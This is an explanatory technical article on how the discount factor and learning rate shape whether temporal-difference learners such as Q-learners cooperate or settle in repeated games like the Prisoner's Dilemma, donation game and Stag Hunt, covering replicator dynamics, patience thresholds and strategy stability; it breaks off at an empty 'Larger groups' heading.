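# How Discount Factors and Learning Rates Affect Whether Reinforcement Learners Cooperate and Settle

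## What the two parameters do, and what counts as cooperation or stability

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a computer program, the agent, learns how to behave from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, tries actions, estimates how much reward they bring, and comes to favour those with higher estimates. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the agent revises an estimate after each step instead of waiting for the final outcome. It uses the reward it has just received and its current estimate of future rewards. Two parameters control the revision. The discount factor, γ, is at least 0 and less than 1, and sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. An agent with a high γ is called patient, and one with a low γ is called myopic. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the gap between the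 old estimate and the new evidence that one revision closes.

For a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, the discount factor and learning rate mostly determine how far ahead the agent looks and how fast it learns. When several TD learners share a game, the two parameters also help determine whether the learners end up cooperating, exploiting each other, cycling or behaving chaotically. Physicists, economists and computer scientists have all studied this problem.

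### One update, with numbers

The TD algorithm that appears most often in this research is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s of its environment and every action a. The number estimates the total discounted reward that the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it knows how. Suppose it takes a in state s, receives a reward r and finds itself in a new state s′. It then changes one entry of the table:

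Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The term max_b Q(s′, b) is the highest entry among the actions b available in the new state. The sum r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) is the new evidence, or target, and the whole bracket is the TD error, which is the target minus the old estimate. Every other entry in the table stays the same, since the agent has learned nothing about actions it did not take.

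For example, an agent in a game with only one state, where s′ is always s, might currently value cooperating at 10 and defecting at 8. It cooperates and receives 3.

| | γ = 0.4, target 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 | γ = 0.9, target 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 10 becomes 9.7 | 10 becomes 10.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 10 becomes 8.5 | 10 becomes 11 |

Here the learning rate changes only the size of the step, while the discount factor changes its direction. The same reward lowers the myopic agent's estimate of the value of cooperation and raises the patient agent's. This happens because a reward of 3 in every round forever has a discounted sum of 3/(1−γ), which is 5 at γ = 0.4 and 30 at γ = 0.9, so an estimate of 10 is too high for the myopic agent and too low for the patient one.

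In the same sum, the weights on successive rewards are 1, γ, γ² and so on. They add up to 1/(1−γ), the agent's horizon, which roughly measures how far ahead it looks. The horizon is about 1.7 steps at γ = 0.4, 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and at γ = 0.9 those after the first ten carry about 35% of the total weight. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, mention another common reading of γ, as the agent's belief about the probability that the game continues for another round. On that reading, 1/(1−γ) is the number of rounds the agent expects to play.

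A higher γ also slows learning. If the agent above kept receiving 3 for cooperating, its target would rise with its estimate, so each update would close only a fraction α(1−γ) of the distance to the final value. With α = 0.1, halving that distance takes about 11 updates at γ = 0.4, about 69 at γ = 0.9 and almost 700 at γ = 0.99. An experiment that raises γ while holding α fixed therefore changes both how much the agent values future rewards and how fast it learns.

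### Other learners, and how they choose

SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) replaces the maximum in the target with the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is exploratory. An actor-critic learner keeps a separate table of state values (the critic) and uses the errors in those values to adjust its preference for each action (the actor).

These agents need a rule for choosing actions from their estimates, and they cannot always take the action that looks best, because the estimate for an action never improves if they never try it. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1−ε and otherwise picks at random among all its actions. A Boltzmann agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is a temperature. Many authors write exp(βQ) instead and call β = 1/T the intensity of choice.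 Agents explore a lot when the temperature is high, or equivalently when β is low.

The two rules behave very differently when the estimates are close. With estimates of 10 for cooperating and 8 for defecting, an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 cooperates 95% of the time, and a Boltzmann agent with T = 1 does so 88% of the time. If the estimates move to 9.01 and 9, the ε-greedy agent still cooperates 95% of the time, but the Boltzmann agent does so only about 50% of the time. If defection's estimate then becomes slightly higher, the ε-greedy agent's rate drops to 5%.

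The Boltzmann rule also makes it harder to compare discount factors across papers. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2019), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, multiply every reward by 1−γ to keep values on the same scale as the payoffs at any discount factor, but Goll and colleagues do not. The scaling never changes which action looks best, but it shrinks the gaps between estimates, and the Boltzmann rule's choice probabilities depend on those gaps. At γ = 0.9, the gap of 2 in the example becomes 0.2, so with β = 1 the agent cooperates 55% of the time instead of 88%.

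### The games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs are usually labelled as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997): R is the reward when both cooperate, P the punishment when both defect, T the temptation payoff of a lone defector, and S the sucker's payoff of a lone cooperator, with T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Many authors add the condition R ≥ (T + S)/2, which ensures that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

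The table gives one player's payoffs in this game and two others. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs are the ones Goll and colleagues use, and the Stag Hunt payoffs come from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026).

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | R = 3 | S = 0 | T = 5 | P = 1 |
| Donation game | b − c | −c | b | 0 |
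| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The donation game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b, where b > c > 0. Defecting saves exactly c whatever the other player does, so the ratio c/b measures how hard cooperation is. The payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 do not fit this form, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

The Stag Hunt is a problem of trust. Both players do best if they hunt stag together, but a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the partner does, and stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag with probability above 2/3. If the players do not randomise, the game has two Nash equilibria (outcomes from which neither player gains by changing alone): both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. The only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

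Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma is not enough to support cooperation because, as Garrido-Merchán points out, agents whose policies ignore the past can sustain only what is already an equilibrium of the single round. If each agent can condition its choice on what both players did in the previous round, those actions serve as a state, and defecting today changes tomorrow's state. The repeated game is then a stochastic game, one whose state changes depending on the players' actions, and the discount factor determines how much weight each agent gives to the later effects of its current choice.

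The state can also be something outside the players. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a donation game whose environment is either productive or degraded, and cooperation yields a larger benefit when it is productive. Mutual cooperation keeps the environment productive or restores it, and a single defection degrades it for the next round.

An agent that remembers one round has four possible states and two actions, which gives sixteen deterministic policies. Four of these come up often. The state labels in the table put the agent's own last action first, so CD means that the agent cooperated and the other player defected.

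| Policy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Two copies, after one accidental defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | D | D | D | D | (they defect anyway) |
| Grim Trigger | C | D | D | D | both defect from then on |
| Tit-for-Tat | C | D | C | D | they take turns defecting |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | C | D | D | C | one round of mutual defection, then cooperation |

The last column matters because learning agents explore, and every exploratory move is an accident to the partner. Grim Trigger has the harshest punishment and is the oldest idea here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described it in the early 1950s, in comments on a draft report of the first Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. Win-Stay Lose-Shift punishes for only one round, after which both players return to cooperating because mutual defection counts as a loss.

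### Cooperative is one thing, stable another

Cooperation is how often the agents choose C. An equilibrium is stable if the learning process returns to it after a small disturbance, whether or not the outcome is desirable. Cooperation and stability can each occur without the other, though the interesting result is usually stable cooperation.

Mutual defection is the simplest case of stability without cooperation. Geng and colleagues prove that, for Q-learners, the value estimates of a set of policies are a stable equilibrium of the averaged learning equations if every action the policies prescribe is strictly the best reply in every situation the agents can observe. In the one-shot donation game, mutual defection is the only pair of actions that meets this condition, and it does so at any exploration rate. Tit-for-Tat does not meet it, because a learner facing Tit-for-Tat does better by switching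 to unconditional cooperation if it is patient enough, and to unconditional defection if it is not. Two learners therefore do not settle on Tit-for-Tat.

Cooperation without stability is more misleading, since it can look like success. Goll and colleagues found settings in which two Q-learners with no memory cooperate for so long that an observer would think they had settled, although the model has no equilibrium there. This cooperation is metastable, meaning that it lasts a very long time but eventually ends. Geng and colleagues describe a similarly misleading case, in which agents keep cooperating only because they explore too little to discover that defecting brings a higher reward.

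A third possibility is that the agents never settle. If they keep exploring and keep a constant learning rate, a run of bad luck can always reverse the order of two estimates and move the pair to other policies. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore measure the share of time that the agents spend in cooperative policies rather than where learning converges. This seems the better measure for any system that keeps learning while in use. Their "cooperation" is a different quantity from that of a study which lets exploration fade to zero, and one can be high where the other is low.

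Even within a single run, whether an agent counts as a cooperator depends on how its behavior is reported. Reinforcement learning researchers usually report the action with the highest estimated value as what the agent has learned. Goll and colleagues instead report the Boltzmann probabilities of the actions. An agent that estimates 9.01 for cooperating and 9 for defecting is a cooperator by the first convention, although its Boltzmann probability of cooperating is only about one half.

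### Why the usual guarantees fail

For a single agent, Q-learning's estimates provably converge to the correct values if the rules of the environment never change, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and it lowers its learning rate on a suitable schedule. The proof relies on the discount factor, γ. The averaged update replaces each entry in a table of estimates with its expected target. Applying this update to any two tables shrinks the largest difference between them by at least the factor γ, so repeating it brings every starting table toward the same, correct values.

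With a second learner, the premise no longer holds. In the Stag Hunt, if the partner hunts stag 90% of the time, hunting stag earns 3.7 on average against 3 for hare, so the agent is right to prefer stag. If the partner's share falls to 50%, stag earns only 2.5 and the agent's estimates are wrong, even though the rules of the game haven't changed. The agent adjusts, which changes what is best for the partner, who adjusts in turn. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays the same.

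*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* notes that that shift voids the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms. The theorem still holds if the partner's policy is fixed. Garrido-Merchán explains that there is still one correct table of values at any given moment, but it changes as the partner learns. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) adds that the effect is stronger when agents know less about each other's policies, and independent Q-learners know nothing about them.

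Lowering the learning rate α is the standard way to reduce noise when a single agent learns, but it has mixed effects when an agent learns alongside a partner. A lower α makes the agent slower to adapt to its partner, but it also makes the agent's own behavior change more slowly, so the partner has a steadier target to learn from. Meylahn and Schäfer keep α constant so that agents stay responsive to change, since an agent whose α has shrunk almost to zero cannot follow a partner that is still changing.

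The problem extends beyond Q-learning. Garrido-Merchán restates Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem that no smooth, deterministic learning rule without memory leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game if each agent knows its own payoffs but not those of the others. Some rules that combine randomness with two rounds of memory do better, at least in games that have an equilibrium without randomisation.

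The theorem allows learners to converge in particular games, but Goll and colleagues found that raising the discount factor can make two memoryless Q-learners oscillate even in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Convergence seems most likely in this game because defecting is the better action whatever the partner does. Although the best action never changes, the partner's changing behavior still affects how much each action is worth, and that is enough to cause oscillation.

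## From noisy learning to equations of motion

An oscillation of this kind is hard to recognise in a single run because the agents choose their actions partly at random. A dip in cooperation may come from the game or from a few unlucky rounds. Researchers therefore average over the randomness to derive a deterministic rule that maps the agents' current policies to their next ones, and then look for equilibria, cycles and chaos in that rule.

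### The replicator equation

The oldest rule of this type comes from biology. Imagine a large population with several types of individual, where x_i is the share of type i, f_i is its fitness (its reproductive success) and f̄ is the average fitness of the population. The replicator equation is

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

In the replicator equation, a type's share of the population grows if its fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015) explain in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* that the equation can also describe one learning agent. The types become the agent's actions, the shares become the probabilities of choosing them, and fitness becomes expected reward.

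In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent whose partner currently cooperates half the time earns 1.5 on average by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the agent cooperates 80% of the time, it averages 1.8. Cooperating earns 0.3 less than the agent's average, so the probability of cooperating falls at a rate of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If the partner is learning too, a second equation describes the partner's policy, and each equation contains the other agent's current probabilities.

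Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved a mathematical link between the replicator equation and Cross learning, a rule that uses no value estimates. After an action earns a reward r between 0 and 1, the agent moves that action's probability a fraction r of the way to 1 and shrinks the probabilities of all other actions by the same fraction. Averaged over the agent's random choices, the change in an action's probability is that probability times the gap between the action's expected reward and the agent's average reward, which is the right-hand side of the replicator equation. Individual steps vary around this average, but as they become smaller and correspondingly more frequent, the variation cancels out and learning approaches the path the equation predicts. Garrido-Merchán describes this as a limit in the learning rate, not in population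 size. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated Cross learners with steps a thousandth of their normal size, and the learners closely followed the predicted curves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Matching Pennies (a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ).

Q-learners need a longer equation, because they also explore. According to Barfuss and colleagues, two groups derived it independently in 2003. One was Sato and Crutchfield, in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, and the other was Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*. For a Boltzmann agent with temperature T in a game with one state, where R_i is the expected reward of action i and R̄ the agent's average reward, it is

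dx_i/dt = (α/T) x_i (R_i − R̄) − α x_i (ln x_i − Σ_k x_k ln x_k)

The first term is the replicator equation again. The second moves probability from common actions to rare ones. Tuyls and colleagues compare the two terms to selection and mutation. Sato and Crutchfield derived the second term by letting the agents' memory of past rewards decay, and it vanishes when their memory is perfect. The second term can therefore be interpreted as either exploration or forgetting.

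The learning rate α multiplies both terms, so changing it makes learning faster or slower along the same path. The discount factor does not appear because, with a single state, the agent's current action does not affect the value of the future, and that value cancels when the agent compares actions. Studying patience therefore requires a model with several states.

### Learning from an infinite batch

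Barfuss and colleagues supplied one in 2019. In their model the agents repeat the following routine:

1. They play K rounds without changing their policies, and store what happens.
2. For every state and action, each agent averages the TD errors from the rounds in which it took that action in that state.
3. Each agent changes its estimates by α times these averages, and the Boltzmann rule turns the new estimates into a new policy.

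With K = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning. Geng and colleagues show that the noise in the averages shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch 100 times larger is ten times less noisy. As K goes to infinity, the averages become exact expectations, which one can calculate from the payoffs, the transition probabilities and the agents' current policies. This requires that the agents keep returning to every state and keep trying every action there. Barfuss and colleagues exclude environments with states that the agents can never leave, so the agents keep returning to every state. They also keep trying every action, because the Boltzmann rule gives each one some probability.

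One more step removes the value estimates from the model. The Boltzmann rule weights each action by exp(βQ), with β = 1/T, so adding αD to an estimate multiplies that weight by exp(αβD). If X(s, a) is the probability of action a in state s, and D(s, a) is the averaged TD error, the new policy is therefore

X_new(s, a) = X(s, a) exp[αβ D(s, a)] / Σ_b X(s, b) exp[αβ D(s, b)]

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. For Q-learning, the averaged error has three parts:

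D(s, a) = (1−γ) R(s, a) + γ N(s, a) − (1/β) ln X(s, a)

R(s, a) is the current reward, averaged over what the other agents do and which state comes next. N(s, a) is the future value, which is the value of the best action in the next state, averaged in the same way. Barfuss and colleagues calculate N(s, a) from the true values under the current policies instead of the agent's own estimates, arguing that infinitely many interactions justify this. This is a stronger idealisation than averaging alone, because a real agent's estimates of later states can lag behind changes in a partner's policy.

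The last part is forgetting. An ordinary TD error subtracts the old estimate, but this one subtracts (1/β) ln X(s, a) instead. The two terms differ only by an amount that is the same for every action in the state, so the difference cancels in the policy update. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so subtracting it favors rarely chosen actions and pulls the policy back toward equal probabilities.

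In the earlier example, suppose the agent cooperates 80% of the time against a partner who cooperates half the time, with γ = 0, β = 1 and α = 0.1. The averaged error is 1.5 + 0.22 = 1.72 for cooperating and 3 + 1.61 = 4.61 for defecting. About 1.5 of the difference comes from reward and 1.39 from forgetting. The update multiplies the odds of defecting by exp(0.289), or 1.33, and cooperation falls from 80% to 75%. If the partner never changed, the agent would end up cooperating 18% of the time, because at that rate the effect of forgetting, which favors cooperation, cancels the effect of reward, which favors defection.

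SARSA has the same equation except that N averages over the actions the agent would actually take in the next state. The actor-critic learner has no forgetting term, because its TD error subtracts the critic's value for the whole state, which is the same for all actions. Without that term, nothing pulls the policy back from the extremes, and Barfuss and colleagues found that actor-critic learners tend to get stuck playing one action with certainty. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the forgetting term back by rewarding the actor for staying unpredictable, with a weight η that works as a temperature. Instead of using batches, they make the critic learn so much faster than the actor that its values are practically correct before the policy moves. In one simulation, the critic's learning rate was 0.01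 and the actor's was 0.0000001. The resulting equation again has a replicator term plus an exploration term, but there is now one equation for each agent in each state. An action gains probability if its long-run value exceeds the average value of the state.

Goll and colleagues report that Barfuss found good agreement between these equations and learners using batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 interactions per update, but not at smaller batch sizes. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) plots a run with batches of only five, which appears as a jagged line over the smooth arrows of the replicator equation. Noise aside, ordinary one-step Q-learning also departs from the equations because it updates only the action just taken. Barfuss (2021), in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*, acknowledges confusion about how to interpret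 such equations. It seems safest to treat them as an exact account of an idealised learner and to check any conclusion about a practical algorithm by simulation.

### Direction and speed

With two actions, the update becomes simpler in terms of the log-odds of cooperating, L = ln(X(C)/X(D)). This is 0 when the agent cooperates half the time and positive when it cooperates more often. Dividing the update for C by the update for D gives

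L_new = (1−α) L + α β G

where G is the advantage of cooperating over defecting, counting current reward and future value but not forgetting:

G = (1−γ) [R(C) − R(D)] + γ [N(C) − N(D)]

Each update moves the log-odds a fraction α of the way from their current value to the target βG, where α is the learning rate. The discount factor and the intensity of choice determine the target.

In the donation game with a changing environment, γ can reverse the direction of learning. In the productive state, cooperating costs c. If the partner cooperates with probability x, cooperating also keeps the environment productive with probability x, whereas defecting always degrades it. So G = −(1−γ)c + γxΔ, where Δ is the difference in value between the productive and degraded states. Suppose c = 1, x = 0.5 and Δ = 1. At γ = 0.2, G is −0.7 and learning moves toward defection. At γ = 0.9, G is +0.35 and learning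 moves toward cooperation. In a full calculation Δ would also change, since it depends on γ and on both policies. With everything else fixed, the intensity of choice cannot reverse the sign of G, but it determines how far from 0 the target lies, and so how consistently the agent eventually chooses the better action.

If G never changed, L would approach its target without passing it at any learning rate below 1. With two learners, however, G depends on the partner's policy. When α is large, each agent moves most of the way to a target it calculated from the other's old policy, but both targets change as the policies do.

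Barfuss and colleagues compared learning rates (α) of 0.02 and 0.8 from two starting points in a two-state Prisoner's Dilemma, with γ = 0.45 and β = 5. The higher rate mostly just sped up learning, but it made Q-learning agents that began at one of the starting points circle around an equilibrium instead of reaching it. Their average reward on the cycle was about the same as at the equilibrium, so this overshooting may do little harm for some purposes.

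This kind of overshooting can only happen in a model with discrete steps. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011) compares a discrete map of much the same form with the continuous equations of Sato and Crutchfield. The continuous version is an approximation. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* derives it by assuming, without proof, that the limit is valid when the intensity of choice is small. Barfuss and colleagues warn that the two versions can behave quite differently. Their own model uses discrete time, which is why α can affect more than speed in it.

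### When the discount factor also changes exploration

Barfuss and colleagues multiply the reward by 1−γ and Goll and colleagues do not, which can mislead anyone who compares papers. Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, keep the factor when they extend the equations to agents that see only part of the state. Both papers by Geng and colleagues leave it out.

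The consequences are easiest to see in a game where patience should make no difference, such as a donation game with c = 1 between two agents without memory. Defecting always earns an agent 1 more than cooperating, and the choice doesn't affect future rewards. In the infinite-batch model, the target log-odds of cooperating are −β(1−γ) with scaled rewards and −β with unscaled ones. The table shows how often an agent cooperates once learning has settled.

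| Discount factor γ | Scaled rewards, β = 5 | Unscaled rewards, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 49% | 0.7% |

The agents have no more reason to cooperate at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0, though the middle column alone might suggest that patience produces cooperation. Scaling has shrunk the gap between their estimates from 1 to 0.01, and a Boltzmann agent with β = 5 chooses almost at random between values that close.

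The correction is simple. If a study with unscaled rewards uses an intensity of choice β′, the equivalent value for scaled rewards is

β = β′/(1−γ)

For β′ = 5, this means β = 50 at γ = 0.9 and β = 500 at γ = 0.99. Every entry in the middle column is then 0.7%. The learning rate needs no adjustment, as long as the starting estimates are scaled along with the rewards.

Leaving the rewards unscaled does not fully separate patience from exploration either. A single immediate extra reward of 1 creates a gap of 1 between unscaled estimates at any discount factor. But if an action brings an extra 1 in every round from now on, the gap equals the agent's horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. In their work on exploration, Geng and colleagues prove that gaps cannot exceed 2R*/(1−γ), where R* is the largest reward or penalty in the game. At a fixed temperature, raising γ can therefore make agents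 explore much less in games where actions have lasting effects. With scaled rewards, the lasting advantage creates a gap of 1 at every γ, while the gap from the single reward shrinks as γ rises.

The rescaling formula therefore makes two papers comparable, but it cannot show whether an effect of γ within either paper comes from patience or from altered exploration. Separating the two requires varying the temperature as well. This problem does not arise for ε-greedy agents, because they respond only to the order of their estimates. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues derive conditions for stable cooperation among ε-greedy Q-learners, so these conditions hold under either convention.

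## How much patience cooperation needs

Game theorists in economics derived similar conditions decades ago, when they worked out how patient two players must be before neither gains by breaking off cooperation. They assumed that players know the game, remember everything that has happened and don't have to learn. The thresholds for learners are often the same, but some policies that work for perfect reasoners fail for agents that learn by trial and error.

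### The threshold for perfect reasoners

Suppose both players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma use Grim Trigger. A player who keeps cooperating collects R in every round, which is worth R/(1−γ) in total. A player who defects collects T once, and after that can do no better than P, because the partner never cooperates again. Defecting is therefore worth T + γP/(1−γ). Multiplying both totals by 1−γ shows that cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1−γ)T + γP, which rearranges to

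γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. Garrido-Merchán calculates the totals below, at and above it. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 5.67. At γ = 0.5, both are worth 6. At γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5.

No punishment is harsher than permanent defection, so when γ is below 1/2 no policy can make permanent mutual cooperation an equilibrium of this game, however much the players remember. Garrido-Merchán concludes that an experimenter who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 has measured the threshold and not a property of the learning algorithm. This is convincing at 0.4, but at 0.6 mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the algorithm may well determine which of the two the agents reach.

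The folk theorem generalises the calculation. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a well-known version in 1986. It covers every pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than a hostile partner could hold them to. For each such pair, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields those payoffs if the players are patient enough and share a source of randomness. The threats that support the equilibrium are credible because carrying them out is in the players' own interest.

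In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. The cooperative pair (3, 3) therefore qualifies, but Garrido-Merchán points out that (4.3, 1.01) does too. In that case, one player exploits the other in roughly two rounds out of three, and the exploited player accepts this because resisting would bring only 1 per round. Patience thus makes both cooperation and lopsided arrangements possible.

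### The criterion for learners

A Nash equilibrium only requires players' strategies to be optimal in the situations that arise when they follow them. Two players who always cooperate never see how they would respond to a defection. Learning agents explore, so they do reach the situations that follow a defection, and they keep a separate value estimate for each situation.

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues therefore test every situation. They pick a policy for each agent and calculate what an agent would earn by taking a given action once and then following its policy, while the others follow theirs. The policies are stable under learning if the prescribed action is strictly best in every situation. If another action is strictly better in even one situation, the averaged learning equations have no equilibrium in which the agents' highest estimates match those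 policies.

The proof requires every prescribed action to be strictly best, so that the smallest gap between a best and a second-best action is positive. A disturbance that moves each estimate by less than half this gap cannot change which action looks best anywhere. ε-greedy agents respond only to which action looks best, so their behavior stays the same. Each agent then faces partners whose behavior is fixed, which removes the moving target problem close to such a point. The single-agent argument therefore applies again: the updates shrink the errors, and the estimates return to their old values.

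Geng and colleagues prove that the same test works for actor-critic learners, whose probability of choosing each inferior action shrinks at a rate proportional to that action's gap. The argument does not apply directly to Boltzmann Q-learners, because even the smallest change in their estimates slightly changes their behavior.

### Forgiveness costs patience

In the donation game, the situation that matters for Grim Trigger is the one after mutual cooperation. Cooperating there is worth (b−c)/(1−γ), and defecting is worth b followed by nothing. Cooperation is strictly better when

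γ > c/b

This is the same as the economists' threshold, since T−R = c and T−P = b. In the other three situations, the partner is about to defect and will keep defecting, so cooperating would only waste c.

Win-Stay Lose-Shift punishes for only one round. An agent that defects against it earns b in the first round and 0 in the second, and by the third round it is back where it would have been anyway. Only two rounds need comparing: (b−c) + γ(b−c) for cooperating against b for defecting. The condition is

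γ > c/(b−c)

After mutual defection the partner also cooperates, so the comparison is the same. After a mismatch the partner defects, and defecting too earns more immediate reward and is the quickest way back to cooperation.

With b = 5 and c = 1, Grim Trigger needs γ above 0.2 and Win-Stay Lose-Shift needs γ above 0.25. The latter punishes defection less, so agents must care more about the future for it to deter them. If b is less than twice c, the Win-Stay Lose-Shift threshold exceeds 1, so the strategy can't sustain cooperation however patient the agents are.

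For general payoffs, the condition for Win-Stay Lose-Shift becomes γ > (T−R)/(R−P). With the textbook payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the right-hand side is 2/2, so γ would have to exceed 1. Over the two rounds in which the payoffs differ, cooperating brings 3 + 3γ and defecting brings 5 + γ. At γ = 0.99 the totals are 5.97 and 5.99. Raising γ narrows the gap but never reverses it, so with rare exploration Win-Stay Lose-Shift is not stable at any permitted discount factor. This result depends heavily on the payoffs, since the threshold would drop to 0.6 if R were 3.5 instead of 3. Researchers who use the textbook payoffs may not notice that they have chosen a game in which one of the best-known cooperative policies narrowly fails.

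### Why Tit-for-Tat drops out

Garrido-Merchán shows that Tit-for-Tat is a best reply to itself, on the path of play, once the discount factor γ reaches (T−R)/(R−S), which is 2/3 with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The most tempting deviation is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. At γ = 0.6, alternating is worth 7.81, steady cooperation 7.5 and steady defection 6.5. At γ = 0.8, steady cooperation is worth 15 and alternating 13.9.

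Under learning, Tit-for-Tat fails at every discount factor. A partner who plays Tit-for-Tat copies the agent's last action, so if the agent has just cooperated, the partner will cooperate next, whatever the partner did in the last round. The agent's prospects are therefore the same after CC as after CD. Tit-for-Tat prescribes cooperation after CC and defection after CD, but these actions cannot both be strictly best when the prospects are the same.

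Geng and colleagues find that in the donation game the advantage of cooperating is in fact identical in all four situations. With negligible exploration it equals

(γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

The sign changes at γ = c/b. Learners with a higher discount factor abandon Tit-for-Tat for unconditional cooperation, while those with a lower one abandon it for unconditional defection.

### When the environment does the punishing

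Unconditional cooperation is never stable in the ordinary repeated donation game, because an agent has no reason to give up c when its partner cooperates no matter what. This changes in the game with two environments, where cooperation brings b_A in the productive state and b_B in the degraded one.

Suppose both agents always cooperate and one of them defects once. The defector saves c now, but the next round takes place in the degraded state, where the partner's cooperation is worth b_B instead of b_A. Mutual cooperation in that round then restores the environment, so the damage lasts for one round. The calculation is the same if the environment is already degraded, because a defection then delays the recovery by one round. Unconditional cooperation is stable when

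γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

With b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3. The threshold depends on the difference between b_A and b_B. If b_B were 4, no discount factor below 1 would suffice, because a player would lose no more from degradation than from cooperating.

The agents can also cooperate in the productive state and stop cooperating in the degraded one. That policy needs only γ > c/b_A, or 0.2 here, because degradation becomes permanent and works like Grim Trigger. Reputation can also take the place of memory or environment. Under one simple rule for assigning reputations, Geng and colleagues obtain the condition γq > c/b, where q is the chance that an agent sees its partner's reputation.

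Exploration changes all these thresholds. The table gives the discount factors at which each policy is stable, calculated from Geng and colleagues' exact formulas with b = b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1.

| Policy | Almost no exploration | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim Trigger | above 0.20 | 0.203 to 0.985 | 0.234 to 0.889 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | above 0.25 | above 0.256 | above 0.317 |
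| Cooperate only in the productive state | above 0.20 | 0.202 to 0.985 | 0.226 to 0.883 |
| Always cooperate, two-state game | above 0.33 | above 0.337 | above 0.369 |

The two policies with permanent punishment have an upper limit on patience as well as a lower one. Grim Trigger breaks down when agents are too patient, even if exploration is rare. When two Grim Trigger agents are stuck in mutual defection at ε = 0.01 and one cooperates deliberately, the other has a 0.5% chance (half of ε) of cooperating by accident in the same round. Both would then have seen mutual cooperation and would resume it.

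Trying to restore cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by 1. At γ = 0.9, renewed cooperation is worth about 38, so a 0.5% chance of obtaining it in the next round is worth only 0.17. At γ = 0.999, it is worth about 660 because the agent looks much further ahead, and the same chance is worth 3.3. The patient agent therefore learns to keep trying and no longer plays Grim Trigger. If exploration becomes even rarer, the upper limit on γ moves toward 1 but does not disappear. At ε = 0.001, it is 0.9985.

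Win-Stay Lose-Shift has no such limit, because it leads back to cooperation. In simulations by Geng and colleagues with these payoffs, agents that began by always defecting learned Win-Stay Lose-Shift in the repeated game and unconditional cooperation in the two-state game. This fits the table, since the simulations used γ = 0.999 and a final exploration rate of 0.01, beyond the upper limits of the two harsher policies. But γ = 0.999 is also far above all the lower limits, so these results do not show where cooperation first becomes stable. The table by itself also does not explain why the agents stopped defecting, since defection is stable at every discount factor in the repeated game.

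### Larger groups

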